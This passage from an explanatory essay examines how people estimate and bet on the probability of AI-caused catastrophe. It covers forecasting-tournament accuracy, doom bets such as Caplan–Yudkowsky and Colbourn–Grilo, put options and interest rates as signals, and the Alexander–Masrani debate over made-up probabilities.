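By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. That September, the institute published *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, which compared the forecasts with the results.

The experts were less wrong than the superforecasters about AI progress. The table shows the average probability each group gave to the results AI systems achieved.

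| Test of AI systems | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The experts gave each result between two and four times the probability that superforecasters did. All four results reflect the same surprise, that language models improved very quickly, so they should not be counted as four separate victories for the experts.

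The experts' lead didn't extend to every subject. On green hydrogen, the median expert expected a cost of $3.50 per kilogram in 2024 and the median superforecaster $4.50, but the actual cost was $7.50. On capturing carbon dioxide from the air, experts expected 0.60 million tonnes a year and superforecasters 0.32 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. In both fields the experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters did. So the AI experts may have done better partly because specialists tend to expect rapid change in their own field, and AI did change rapidly.

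Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. The gap between the most and least accurate groups was 0.18 standard deviations, too small to distinguish from chance. Both groups did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. But individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute attributes this to the many questions about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly.

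The success of the no-change rule is a reason to be cautious about short-run records. The rule gives extinction a probability of zero every year, and it will have a perfect record unless extinction occurs. A forecaster can score well on a few dozen mostly uneventful questions because she understands the dangers or because she always expects things to stay the same.

The institute had hoped to use short-run accuracy to judge whose long-run estimates deserve more trust. But when it compared participants' accuracy with their estimates of several long-term risks, including extinction, every correlation was close to zero. So nobody can cite the tournament to show that good forecasters think the risk is either small or large. Accuracy may still be relevant, because the 38 questions measured each person's skill only roughly and most weren't about AI.

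Other forecasting records don't settle the question either. One commenter on the institute's 2023 announcement wrote that Metaculus and Samotsvety, a small team of forecasters, had done very well in recent competitions and gave higher estimates of AI risk than the average superforecaster. The commenter admitted to having noticed only a handful of cases and to also thinking the risk was high.

The next large group of tournament questions will resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who wrote *Superintelligence*, will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. If he has, the experts will again have been closer on the speed of AI progress, but that wouldn't show which group is right about what happens after AGI arrives.

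## Offers to bet on catastrophe

Nobody will be able to grade forecasts of extinction by 2100 in time to use them. A bet looks like a quicker test, because people have to decide now which odds to accept, and they lose money if they decide badly. Many people who worry about AI challenge doubters to bet against any p(doom) they consider too high, while the economists Tyler Cowen and Bryan Caplan challenge the worried to bet money on their own estimates.

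The odds a person accepts are evidence of her credence. In *our bet on whether the ai market will crash*, Remmelt and Marcus agreed that Remmelt would pay $5,000 if the AI market didn't crash by the end of 2026, and that Marcus would pay $25,000 if it did. Remmelt expects to profit if he thinks the chance of a crash is above 5,000/30,000, or about 16.7%, and Marcus expects to profit if he thinks it is lower. We can't tell from the bet how far each man's estimate is from 16.7%, so Remmelt's could be 20% or 90%.

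Betting also makes exaggeration expensive. A person can say "90%" on a podcast without risking any money, but if she really believes 30%, she should expect to lose money on a bet that makes sense only above 90%.

### What a betting price measures

The Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey gave this idea its modern form in his 1926 essay *Truth and Probability*. He suggested measuring how strongly a person believes something by offering her bets and finding the lowest odds she will take. He thought the method was sound but inexact, because an extra pound matters less to a rich person than to a poor one, and because people differ in how much they like gambling.

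The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti independently developed a similar account. In his version, the person names a price for a ticket that pays £100 if an event happens, and an opponent then chooses whether to buy the ticket from her or sell it to her. If she names a price she thinks is too high or too low, she offers her opponent a bargain, so she does best to name the price she thinks is fair. If she names £30 for the £100 ticket, her credence in the event is 30%.

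Ramsey and de Finetti both saw that some sets of prices guarantee a loss. Suppose one ticket pays £100 if an AI system shuts down a national power grid before 2030, and a second pays £100 if no AI system does. A woman will buy or sell the first at £30 and the second at £80. Her opponent sells her both for £110. Exactly one will pay, so she gets £100 back and loses £10 whatever happens. If she had priced them at £30 and £60, her opponent would have bought both for £90 and collected £100, and she would again have lost £10.

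A set of bets that loses whatever happens is called a Dutch book. The woman can avoid this one only if her two prices add up to £100, just as the probabilities of an event and its opposite must add up to 100%. Similar sets of bets guarantee a loss for anyone whose prices break the other rules of probability.

The argument proves that credences should be consistent, but not that they are accurate. For example, no opponent can make a Dutch book against prices of £99 and £1, or against prices of £1 and £99.

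De Finetti's rules also require a single price, which real people can decline to give. A sceptic might buy the grid ticket for £1 or less, sell it for £20 or more, and refuse to trade at any price in between. This doesn't expose him to a Dutch book, because nobody can force him to trade.

Narayanan and Kapoor say that the existing estimates of extinction risk lack support, which is different from saying that 10% is too high. Someone who demands that doubters like them bet against 10% is asking them to back an estimate they haven't made.

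### Paying the pessimist first

A plain bet on extinction can't show how likely someone thinks extinction is, even if she has a firm opinion. A ticket that pays £100 if AI kills everyone is worth nothing to her whether her credence is 1% or 99%, because if that happened there would be nobody to pay her and nothing to buy.

The solution is for the optimist to pay the pessimist now, in return for her promise to repay a larger sum if the world still exists on a given date. If she is right, she has had the money to spend and never has to repay it.

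In January 2017, Caplan made a bet of this kind with Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and was one of the first people to warn that AI could kill everyone. Caplan paid him $100. Yudkowsky must pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, unless "nonaligned AI", meaning AI that doesn't do what people want, ends the world before 1 January 2030.

They had to define the end of the world much more carefully than most people do when they state a p(doom). Caplan wins if there are still biological humans "running around on the surface of the Earth", so he would win even if an AI had taken over and spared a few people. He also wins if somebody deliberately ends the world with an AI under their control.

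To see what accepting these terms implies, suppose the pessimist spends the $100 now and plans to repay from later earnings. Let *p* be her probability of doom before 2030, and let *r* be the real interest rate, which is the rate after inflation. If she discounts later money at this rate, $200 in 13 years is worth 200/(1 + *r*)¹³ to her today. She has to repay only if the world survives, so the bet benefits her if

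100 > (1 − *p*) × 200/(1 + *r*)¹³

which is the same as

*p* > 1 − (1 + *r*)¹³/2

| Real interest rate | Value today of $200 in 2030 | The pessimist gains if her p(doom) is above |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | $200 | 50% |
| 2% | $155 | 35% |
| 4% | $120 | 17% |
| 5.5% | $100 | 0% |

The required p(doom) falls as interest rates rise, and it reaches zero near 5.5% because $100 invested at that rate doubles in 13 years. For this reason, Caplan called the deal "primarily a bet that annualized real interest rates stay below 5.5%".

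The economist Scott Sumner asked in the comments how the bet differed from any other loan, since he wouldn't have to repay his mortgage if the world ended either. His objection is stronger than the table suggests, because Yudkowsky's p(doom) affects his decision only if he can't or won't borrow elsewhere. If he can get a bank loan, he should take whichever offer has the lower repayment, whatever he thinks about AI, because he would owe nothing on either if the world had ended. Suppose a bank would lend him $100 at a real rate of 2%. He would owe $129 in 2030, compared with $200 under Caplan's offer, so the bank loan would be better. At 8%, he would owe the bank $272, and Caplan's offer would be better.

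Drawing on savings has the same effect as a loan. At 2% interest, a pessimist with $155 in the bank could spend it today and be $200 poorer in 2030. Caplan's bet would also leave her $200 poorer in 2030, but it would give her only $100 to spend. If she takes the bet but sets aside enough to repay him, she has to lock up $155 to receive $100, so she has less to spend before the end of the world than if she had never bet.

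Yudkowsky warned readers that the bet didn't necessarily reflect "a strong epistemic stance". He had made two bets of several thousand dollars in 2016, that the program AlphaGo would not beat the Go champion Lee Sedol and that Donald Trump would not become president, and had lost both. Caplan had won every public bet he had made, and Yudkowsky joked that he was using Caplan's talent for winning bets to save the world. Another commenter pointed out that $100 over 13 years is so little compared with Yudkowsky's income that it can't signal much.

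Yudkowsky had already accepted much longer odds. One of Caplan's readers reported paying Yudkowsky $10 in 2008 in return for $1,000, adjusted for inflation, if someone builds a superintelligent AI with the wrong goals and the world survives. Ignoring interest, Yudkowsky should expect to profit if he thinks the chance that he will have to pay is below 1%. He could think so because he expects such an AI to kill everyone or because he doubts that anyone will build one in his lifetime, and accepting the bet doesn't show which reason he had.

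### Greg Colbourn's bets

Greg Colbourn, an investor who supports PauseAI, a group that campaigns to halt development of the most powerful AI systems, has risked far more. In 2024 he thought that AGI was zero to five years away and had about a 90% chance of bringing doom. Vasco Grilo, an effective altruist who had become sceptical about work on existential risk, put the annual risk of extinction at about one in 10 million. Under their bet, Grilo gave €10,000 to PauseAI. If Colbourn or any of his heirs is alive at the end of 2027, Colbourn will pay €20,000, adjusted for US inflation, to Grilo or an organisation that Grilo chooses. Grilo plans to direct the money to an animal welfare charity.

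Colbourn thought there was roughly a 50% chance that he would never have to repay, which made his expected repayment about equal to the €10,000 he received. He also expected his investments to more than double if the world survived. His real motives were to get money to PauseAI while it could still make a difference and to show publicly that he meant what he said.

A critic repeated Sumner's point, telling Colbourn to borrow €10,000, donate it and repay about €15,000 four years later. Colbourn replied that banks had turned him down because his income was small and irregular, although he owned property. He could borrow against his cryptocurrency at about 10% a year, but he might lose the collateral if its price halved. At that rate he would owe about €14,200 by the end of 2027, much less than €20,000 plus inflation. So the bet was an expensive way to raise money, and he was paying the difference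 for publicity.

Others objected that this makes a bet weaker evidence of belief. A bet is supposed to show what someone believes because losing it costs money, but for a campaigner who wants attention for his cause, the publicity partly makes up for the loss.

Grilo took a different risk, that Colbourn would survive but not pay. He assumed that his €10,000 would otherwise have grown by 20% in the stock market over the three years and eight months of the bet. To come out ahead, he needed to expect at least 60% of the repayment, and he expected 90%. His bet therefore shows only that he put the chance of doom or default below 40%. He would have accepted the same terms if he had put the chance of doom at 20%, as long as he trusted Colbourn to pay.

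This limitation is significant because several people who were worried about AI offered to take Grilo's side of the bet. Their offers were consistent with their worry. Someone who thinks there is a 10% chance of doom by the end of 2027 sees a 90% chance of doubling her money, if Colbourn pays, so she can take the same side as someone who puts the risk at almost nothing.

The terms would have to be much finer to distinguish someone who puts the risk at 10% from someone who puts it at 1%. Without interest, the first breaks even by repaying $111 for every $100 received, and the second by repaying $101. Over four years, the interest rates they would be willing to pay differ by about 2.4 percentage points a year. A lender's doubts about whether a stranger will repay an unsecured debt could easily affect the rate by more than that. Yet a government deciding on a costly policy might care a great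 deal whether the risk is 1% or 10%.

A bettor's belief in AI doom may also raise the risk of default. One of Caplan's readers suspected that Yudkowsky would be less likely to repay because of his devotion to the idea, and someone who expects the world to end soon does have little reason to keep savings. Collateral would reassure the optimist, but it is hard to arrange. Colbourn had been told that a contract pledging his house would probably not hold up in court. If he instead put €20,000 into an account controlled by a third party, he would be locking up that money to obtain €10,000, and if he was right about AI he would never get it back. He had been offering similar bets on X for nearly a year, for up to $250,000, and had found one taker, for about $30.

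Colbourn had also tried to interest Caplan in a bet in 2024, without success, but they made one two years later. Caplan (2026), in *Another End-of-the-World Bet*, reports paying Colbourn $250 in return for $500, adjusted for inflation, on 1 January 2030. The sums are small, but these terms test Colbourn's beliefs better than the 2017 terms tested Yudkowsky's. The money doubles in less than four years, a real interest rate of at least 19%. At a discount rate of 2%, a pessimist expects to gain only if her p(doom) is above about 46%. Few people would borrow at 19% above inflation unless they thought there was a good chance they wouldn't have to repay, or valued the publicity.

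In the same post, Caplan taunts people worried about AI catastrophe for not "massively borrowing in order to maximally enjoy their final years". This is a fair challenge to someone who is almost certain of doom by 2030, though it assumes that she would rather enjoy herself than try to prevent it, and that somebody would lend to her. The challenge is weak against someone who shares Hubinger's estimate of just over 10% within a decade. A 10% chance of never having to repay a ten-year loan is worth about one percentage point of interest a year, so she should find a loan at 6% about as attractive as other people find one at 5%. That difference would hardly change how she lives.

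### Betting against the stock market

Financial markets avoid the problem of trust, because an exchange guarantees the payment. In *Mistakes in financial economics* (Marginal Revolution, 2026), Cowen urges people who fear AI to spend $5,000 or $10,000 a year on put options, which give their owner the right to sell shares at a fixed price. If that price is far below today's, the put is cheap and usually expires worthless, but in a crash it pays many times its cost.

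The science writer Tom Chivers expects AI to boost the economy enormously and thinks there is a smaller chance that it kills everyone. Betting against shares would lose money in the first case and be pointless in the second. Cowen replies that many bad scenarios include a period of great alarm, when the owner of a put could cash in well before everyone dies. If the alarm never comes, she can treat the cost of the put as insurance she didn't need. He suspects that worried people don't buy puts because "deep down" they don't expect things to be so bad.

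An example with invented numbers shows what this test measures. Suppose a put pays 50 times its price if the market crashes within a year, so a buyer profits on average only if the chance of a crash is above 2%. Suppose the chance of a crash unrelated to AI is lower, at 1.5%, because sellers of puts, like other insurers, charge more than they pay out on average. A person who thinks there is a 10% chance of extinction from AI within a decade, or about 1% a year, will profit on average only if more than half of that risk comes from scenarios in which the market crashes first, while exchanges are still paying. Someone who expects extinction to come without warning would lose money on average by buying the puts, even if her p(doom) is several times higher.

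So a person's refusal to buy puts is evidence of how they expect disaster to unfold as much as of how likely they think it is. The blog Strange Loop Canon reached a similar conclusion. Its author first thought that worried people should be able to find a trade, which would require an outcome that people can recognise, some idea of the path to it, and other investors who come to agree before it is too late. He eventually conceded that people who expect sudden doom have nothing to trade on, though he complained that their belief is unfalsifiable.

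Many people who worry about AI do invest on the basis of their views, but they bet on rising prices. In *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I*, Yglesias (2026) says that the investment advice he has heard from people in AI safety is mostly to buy shares in companies such as the chipmaker Nvidia. They believe that AI will become enormously powerful and that this might kill everyone, but only the first belief has much effect on share prices in the meantime. Yglesias sees the belief that AI is a bubble as the opposite of their view in market terms. Their profits on Nvidia support their claim about the speed of AI progress, but Strange Loop Canon points out that those profits are not evidence about whether the technology is deadly.

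### Reading doom off interest rates

Interest rates might reveal what investors believe without anyone making a special bet. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argue in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023) that expecting either a boom or extinction should raise real interest rates. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) explains that people who expect to be much richer later want to borrow and spend some of that wealth now, while people who expect to die have little reason to save. In both cases more people want to borrow and fewer want to lend, so lenders can charge more.

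A standard formula, which also goes back to Ramsey, puts rough sizes on these effects. In a simple version,

real interest rate ≈ impatience + yearly chance of extinction + yearly growth in consumption

If impatience is 1% and consumption grows by 1.5% a year, the interest rate is 2.5%. Adding a 10% chance of extinction per decade raises it to about 3.6%. If AI instead makes consumption grow by 10% a year, with no risk of extinction, the rate rises to 11%. A high rate could therefore mean that investors expect rapid growth, fear extinction, or both. A 10% risk per decade would also be hard to detect, because rates move by a percentage point for many other reasons.

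In the original version of their argument, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish noted that real interest rates on loans of 30 to 50 years were low. They concluded that either AI would not transform the economy for a long time or the market was badly wrong.

Yudkowsky replied that the market couldn't be expected to get this right. Traders make money by working out early what everyone will agree on later. Those who foresee a pandemic, for example, profit once people agree that it has started. But if AI kills everyone, nobody will be left to agree that it has, so a bond trader who foresees this gains nothing by acting on it and may lose her job if she is wrong. On his view, low rates mean only that traders don't expect the public to become convinced, in the next few years, that it is about to die.

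One answer is that growth, accidents and public fear might all increase for some years before a catastrophe, giving traders time to profit. Cowen and Chivers disagree about whether there would be such a warning. Market prices can reflect the danger if there is one, but low interest rates offer little reassurance if there isn't.

Studies of how bonds react to AI news haven't produced a clear signal either. Research by Andrews and Farboodi, described in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025), found that long-term US government bond yields fell by a total of about 1.5 percentage points around major language model releases in 2023 and 2024, compared with what they would otherwise have been. By the formula above, this would mean investors became less worried about catastrophe, or less hopeful of an economic boom, when better models came out. But the 2025 paper itself found that yields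 typically rose by about 0.1 percentage points around releases of open models, which anyone can download. With those included, the total effect was hard to distinguish from zero.

In Maresca's (2025) model, people who expect AI to change the economy compete to accumulate wealth before it does, which pushes interest rates up well before any breakthrough. If rates did rise sharply, economists would also have to rule out this explanation before attributing the rise to fear of extinction.

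### Bets on what happens first

In 2026 the AI safety researcher Simon Lermen argued that a pessimist who is paid early has only a short and "mostly useless" time to spend the money, and that an optimist has no reason to expect her to save enough to repay him. He suggested that she instead bet on the passage of laws that would make survival more likely, such as a US moratorium on new data centres. She would win money if the moratorium passed, when she would expect to live long enough to use it, and lose money if it failed, when she would expect to have less time to spend it.

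Suppose she gives a moratorium a 10% chance of passing, and thinks she has a 90% chance of surviving if it passes and a 50% chance if it doesn't. She cares about money only if she survives. Her overall chance of survival is 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 54%, and her chance of both surviving and seeing a moratorium is 9%. A ticket that pays $100 if the moratorium passes is therefore worth up to 9/54 of $100 to her, or about $16.70, although she thinks a moratorium is only 10% likely. Other people who think it is 10% likely will sell her the ticket for $12.

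This gives both sides a reason to trade, but it makes the price harder to interpret. If many pessimists bought such tickets, an official would be wrong to read a price of $16 as a 16% chance of a moratorium. She could in theory infer the buyers' fear of doom from the price, but only if she already knew how likely they thought the moratorium was.

Lermen's readers raised the more practical objection that a person who bets $100 on a moratorium is offering $100 to anyone who takes the other side and helps to block it. A single bet hardly matters, since AI companies already have billions of dollars at stake in such a law, but the incentive would matter more if the betting grew large enough to pay for lobbying. The bet would also tie up money that the pessimist could have spent campaigning for the law.

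Another reader doubted that a pessimist would know which side of the bet to take. If the law passes comfortably, the problem may be solved, and if it never comes close to passing, she may think there is no hope. Extra money might do the most good after a narrow defeat, when more campaigning could change the result. Lermen had been thinking of money she would spend on herself, which is useful to her as long as she survives.

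Bets on AI's abilities and effects are simpler than bets on catastrophe, because both people can expect to be alive and able to pay when the bet is settled. Sceptics offer them too. In *I'm Offering Scott Alexander a Wager About AI's Effects*, the essayist deBoer challenged Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, to a bet on the next three years, complaining that nobody takes scepticism seriously without one. Such bets still take work to set up. Remmelt and Marcus found it hard to define a crash, and agreed that any two of three conditions would count: OpenAI's annual revenue is below $1.6 billion, Anthropic's is below $400 million, and Nvidia's quarterly data centre revenue is below $8.5 billion.

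The sceptic and the worried person in Hickman's example could easily bet on the cyberattack on the US power grid, since he gives it a 1% chance and she gives it 80%. If she pays him £40 now and he owes her £100 if the attack happens, each expects to gain about £40, and one of them will turn out to have been badly wrong about AI-enabled attacks. But even if the attack happened, their estimates of the probability of extinction would still differ by a factor of about 100.

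### What a bet can't do for a government

Colbourn's €20,000 bet gives a minister good reason to think he is sincere. This matters when critics accuse campaigners of inventing their fears. Someone who claims to be certain of doom by 2030 but refuses every reasonable bet on what should happen before then deserves some suspicion. But people often lose bets they made sincerely, as Yudkowsky did twice in 2016. To judge whether Colbourn is right, the minister would have to examine his reasons, which were available before he bet.

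A large market with a good record on AI milestones would give her better evidence than one man's conviction. Its prices would combine the knowledge of many people who lose money when they are wrong, and she could check how often events it priced at 20% had happened. She could reasonably use it to decide when to expect a dangerous capability. She would still have to judge the step from that capability to extinction using estimates that no market can settle.

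Two people who bet have both agreed to the terms, and each loses his own money if he is wrong. If the minister pauses AI development because of Colbourn's estimate, much of the cost falls on companies and workers who never agreed to the bet. If she allows development to continue because Caplan scoffs at the risk, people who never accepted his odds could die. Neither group is obliged to bet against the other, but the minister still has to give both of them her reasons.

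## The claim that a rough estimate is better than none

A minister deciding whether to restrict AI can't wait forever for better evidence, and doing nothing is also a decision. Defenders of p(doom) say that either choice depends on how likely she thinks a catastrophe is, so she may as well give a number that others can examine. Scott Alexander has made the best-known case for this, on his blog Slate Star Codex and its successor, Astral Codex Ten.

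### The case for stating a number

In *If It's Worth Doing, It's Worth Doing With Made-Up Statistics* (Slate Star Codex, 2013), Alexander recalls a probability lesson in which the teacher asked the class to suppose that a computer has a 5% chance of breaking down each month. One student objected to making up a number when they had no idea whether the computer would break. Alexander accepts that the 5% is made up but thinks it still contains information, since most computers don't break in most months. If the true chance were 20%, the guess would be only a quarter of the true figure, but still better than a random number between 0 and 100.

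Alexander acknowledges that this is a low bar. The real alternative to a guess is usually someone's intuition, so he gives an example in which intuition does badly. In it, 1% of the women in a screening programme have breast cancer, the test detects 80% of cancers, and 9.6% of healthy women also test positive. Out of 10,000 women, 80 of the 100 with cancer test positive, along with about 950 of the 9,900 without it. A woman who tests positive therefore has a 7.8% chance of having cancer, but most doctors put it at around 80%.

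A doctor who has forgotten how common the disease is can guess and still do better than that. If she guesses 3%, the calculation gives about 20%. Even a guess of 10%, which is ten times too high, gives 48%. But she has to guess only one of the three numbers. Researchers have measured the test's error rates, and nobody disputes the formula. Someone estimating the chance of extinction by AI has to guess every input, and usually the formula as well.

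Alexander also cites an experiment in which people would pay about as much to save 2,000 birds as to save 200,000. Writing the numbers down makes such a mistake hard to miss. He likes to apply invented models to almost any problem as a second opinion, because their mistakes differ from those of intuition. He doesn't want to rely on them alone, since following a calculation can also lead someone to give everything they own to a crazy cult.

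His later argument, on Astral Codex Ten, is mostly about communication. The phrase "very unlikely" describes both people reaching Pluto by 2050 and people reaching the Andromeda galaxy by then, though only the second would require new laws of physics. Whole percentages give a speaker about 100 options instead of a few vague phrases. Studies have found that even the last digit can be informative, because when superforecasters say 23%, the event happens closer to 23% of the time than 20%. An oil company that relied on forecasts from the Samotsvety team would do better than one that relied on random numbers.

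Some people object when a defender of AI regulation answers their arguments by quoting Yoshua Bengio's 20% estimate for a global catastrophe. Alexander compares this to answering a climate sceptic by saying that climatologists believe in global warming. Neither reply is an argument, but the listener learns from each that a knowledgeable person has found some arguments convincing. The comparison is fair to Bengio, but climatologists largely agree, while AI experts' estimates differ by orders of magnitude. Someone who cites Bengio's 20% has to explain why the listener should trust him over an expert who says 0.1%.

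### What a decision reveals

Alexander's strongest claim is that nobody can avoid estimating. In a passage quoted in *Critical Rationalism and Bayesian Epistemology*, he imagines NASA telling the president that a flying saucer will land within a day. The president has no model of alien visits, but he would probably alert the military, and he wouldn't alert banana plantations. Alexander says this is because the president thinks the aliens are more likely to attack than to ask for bananas, so his decision implies a judgement about probability.

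Vaden Masrani, a machine learning researcher who wrote the reply, thinks this misdescribes how people decide. On his account, the president thinks of several options, looks for flaws in each, asks his advisers to find more, and picks the option that holds up best. This process can also produce better options. When a friend was wondering whether to quit his job, Masrani asked whether he could go part time or take a leave of absence. Comparing the expected value of quitting and staying would have been little help.

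Masrani is right about the value of new options, but his argument still relies on judgements of likelihood. The president in his example rejects the banana plan because it "won't accomplish anything", which is a belief about what the aliens are likely to do.

Alexander's argument, however, doesn't establish a specific percentage. Suppose a military alert costs $50 million and would prevent $10 billion of damage if the aliens attacked. The alert is worth ordering if the chance of an attack is above 0.5%, so a president who orders it might put the chance at 1% or 90%. Similarly, a government that makes AI companies report dangerous incidents reveals very little about its p(doom), because the rule costs little. A government that halts AI development for years because of the risk of extinction needs a much more definite view.

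Masrani also objects to numbers that no data constrain. In *The Precipice*, his 2020 book on existential risk, the philosopher Toby Ord starts from the expert community's view that AI has about a one in two chance of outperforming people at almost every task within a century. Masrani imagines replying that he is an expert too and puts the chance at 0.00001%. A third expert then shouts that it is a thousand times greater than one half, which is impossible. Masrani's point is that nobody learns anything from such an exchange, whichever numbers people give.

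This is a little unfair to Ord, who was reporting many people's views as well as his own. But a survey of guesses shows only what people guess, and Masrani wants their reasons. He also writes that arguments from Alexander and others persuaded him that AI risk deserves time and money, and he didn't need a percentage to reach that view.

### What a percentage leaves out

Alexander would give a 50% chance of heads to a fair coin, to a coin he knows is biased but not in which direction, and to an unknown process whose outcomes someone has arbitrarily labelled "heads" and "tails". He sees no problem in using the same number for all three, because a probability describes the balance between outcomes, not how much the speaker knows. Ordinary answers don't show how much the speaker knows either. He would answer "no" if asked whether vaccines cause autism or whether drinking monkey blood does, although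 dozens of excellent studies support the first answer and none support the second.

In *Contra Scott Alexander on Probability*, an episode of the podcast Increments, Masrani and his co-host Ben Chugg call it "insane" for 50% to mean both "equally likely" and "no idea". The difference matters when someone is deciding whether to look for more evidence. Suppose one coin is fair and another lands on the same side 90% of the time, but nobody knows which side. Each has a 50% chance of landing heads on the first toss. After three heads, the fair coin still has a 50% chance of heads, but the biased coin now has a chance of almost 90%. Three practice tosses are therefore useful only with the biased coin, but a person who is told just "50%" can't tell which coin she has.

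James Goulding, commenting on Alexander's 2013 essay, thought that listeners judge how much a speaker has looked into a question by how he states his estimate. If someone says his computer has "a fairly small chance" of breaking, they assume he hasn't looked into it, but if he says 0.05, they may suppose he has read the technical manual. Alexander agreed that people should clearly label made-up numbers as made up.

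People tend to drop the labels when they repeat a number, as they often did with Hubinger's qualifications. The abstract of *Pay no attention to the Model Behind the Curtain*, a critique of models used in policy, describes the same problem: once a model has produced a number, people tend to take it seriously and rarely examine the model.

In *Good Judgment with Numbers*, the philosopher Richard Chappell (2024) recommends using numbers to inform judgement, rather than either obeying a calculation or ignoring it. In the comments, a reader complained that people repeat a charity estimate of $5,000 as if it were objectively correct. The reply was that giving a best estimate without a range doesn't mean claiming certainty. Leaving out the range is reasonable when it is narrow, but it works badly for p(doom), where the range may run from a negligible risk to a national emergency.

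The podcast's notes also quote the forecaster Michael Story on what governments found useful during the pandemic. Dominic Cummings, then the British prime minister's chief adviser, said that some of the most valuable material he circulated was explanation rather than forecasting. An official facing a new disease wants to know how it spreads and what would stop it, as well as how many cases to expect. She can't learn from a p(doom) of 10% how AI would cause a catastrophe or what would prevent it.

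Masrani doubts that good forecasting records help Alexander's case. Of the 37 events that Alexander gave an 80% chance in 2019, 31 happened. Masrani says this shows only that we can trust Alexander's sense of his own confidence, which a pub quiz would have shown just as well. But a forecaster who can reliably tell likely future events from unlikely ones must know something about those events as well as about his own confidence. Good forecasters' estimates are therefore informative on subjects where they have shown this ability, but nobody has shown it for human extinction.

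### Guesses with and without natural limits

Alexander's argument works best when common sense prevents very large mistakes. titotal illustrates this by asking readers to guess the population of Tanzania. Most don't know it, but they know that the largest countries have about a billion people, and they would probably have heard if Tanzania were a microstate like Vatican City. That leaves a range from about 10,000 to 1 billion, and the middle of this range on a logarithmic scale is about 3 million. Roughly 70 million people live in Tanzania, so a guess of 3 million is too low by a factor of about 20, but it could hardly have been wrong by a factor of a million.

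Even a large amount of data may not usefully narrow estimates of the chance of extinction. Researchers have catalogued more than 13,000 terrorist attacks over 50 years and found that deadlier attacks are rarer in a regular pattern. When titotal extended this pattern to an attack that would kill everyone on Earth, the estimated chance of extinction by terrorism in the next 50 years was 3 in a billion. But titotal advises against taking the result seriously, because it extends a pattern covering three orders of magnitude across another seven. If the trend curved down very slightly, the estimate would be at least a thousand times lower. There is no comparable record of deaths caused by AI.

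A probability can't exceed 100%, so a guess of 10% can be at most ten times too low, but it could be a million times too high. In absolute terms, even that overestimate is wrong by only ten percentage points. The error does little harm if someone uses the guess to justify a cheap precaution, but a lot if the precaution is enormously expensive.

Modesty doesn't solve the problem, as titotal's supervolcano example shows. The friend who gave a 5% chance of a giant eruption at Yellowstone within 50 years had in effect assumed that any event he knew little about must have at least a 1 in 20 chance of happening. The scientific estimate of 1 in 14,000 implies one such eruption about every 700,000 years, while his 5% implies one every thousand years, or around ten since the last ice age. Even with hardly any knowledge of volcanoes, he could have noticed that something was wrong. Estimates of AI catastrophe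 can't be checked this way, because there is no comparable record of past events.

Fear of overconfidence is often justified, though. In another Slate Star Codex essay, Alexander describes experiments in which people who were 99% sure of their answers to true-or-false questions were wrong about 20% of the time. Those who claimed a one-in-a-million chance of being wrong were wrong 5% of the time, or 50,000 times as often as they thought. He cites these results against people who put the chance of human-level AI within a century at one in a million. To deserve such confidence, they would have to be able to make a million similar predictions and get only one wrong.

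Alexander thinks extreme confidence is sometimes justified. A person with one lottery ticket can safely be more than 99.9999% sure of losing. He compares making predictions to throwing darts at a target that is partly red. If half the target is red, as with a true-or-false question, only a superb player can be sure of hitting red. If almost all of it is red, as with a lottery, anyone can. titotal's friend treated the eruption like a true-or-false question.

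Knowing which target extinction by AI resembles requires a model of how it could happen, and the model may be wrong. Alexander mentions investment bankers who calculated that their trading strategy had a 1 in 10¹³⁵ chance of missing its goals in a given year. It missed them the next year, in the financial crisis.

For the same reason, complete ignorance doesn't imply any particular probability. Alexander wrote on Astral Codex Ten that someone with no knowledge about whether AI could destroy the world should say 50%. But suppose this person knows equally little about whether AI, nuclear war or an engineered virus will be the first thing to wipe out humanity. She can't give each 50%, because only one can come first and the total would be 150%. Her answer depends on how she divides up the possibilities, which is the problem of choosing a prior.

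Some of Alexander's readers wanted safeguards. One said that anyone who invents numbers has a duty to check how the conclusion changes when the numbers do. Another suggested the simpler check of making up the numbers several times and ignoring the result if it keeps changing. A third feared that strict rules would stop people from using numbers at all. This reader proposed only that people distrust surprising conclusions based on probabilities below 1 in 10,000, because middling figures like 10% "tend not to fail too badly". Someone asked for evidence of this and got none, and the friend's estimate of 5%, also a middling figure, was 700 times too high.

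### Discounting a noisy estimate

An estimate with large errors can still be useful if the person using it allows for them. As an invented example, suppose people have raised alarms about 1,000 new technologies. Ten of them each have a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, and the other 990 each have a 0.1% chance. An expert labels each technology "10%" or "0.1%" and gets one in five wrong.

She correctly labels eight of the ten dangerous technologies "10%", but she gives the same label to 198 of the safer ones. These 206 technologies would cause about one catastrophe between them, so the average chance for each is about 0.5%. An official who knows how often the expert is wrong should therefore read her "10%" as about 0.5%. The label is still informative, because the technologies she gives it to are about four times as dangerous as the rest.

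Now suppose a catastrophe would cost £100 billion and the official can buy a safeguard that removes all the risk from one technology. The table shows what he gains or loses on average.

| Price of each safeguard | Ignores the labels | Takes "10%" literally | Reads "10%" as 0.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| £300 million | Buys none | Buys 206, gains £38 billion | Buys 206, gains £38 billion |
| £1 billion | Buys none | Buys 206, loses £106 billion | Buys none |

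The expert's estimates are clearly better than nothing when safeguards are cheap. When safeguards are expensive, an official who takes her estimates literally would have been much better off without them. Alexander's claim therefore holds for people who discount a rough estimate properly, but it can fail for people who don't.

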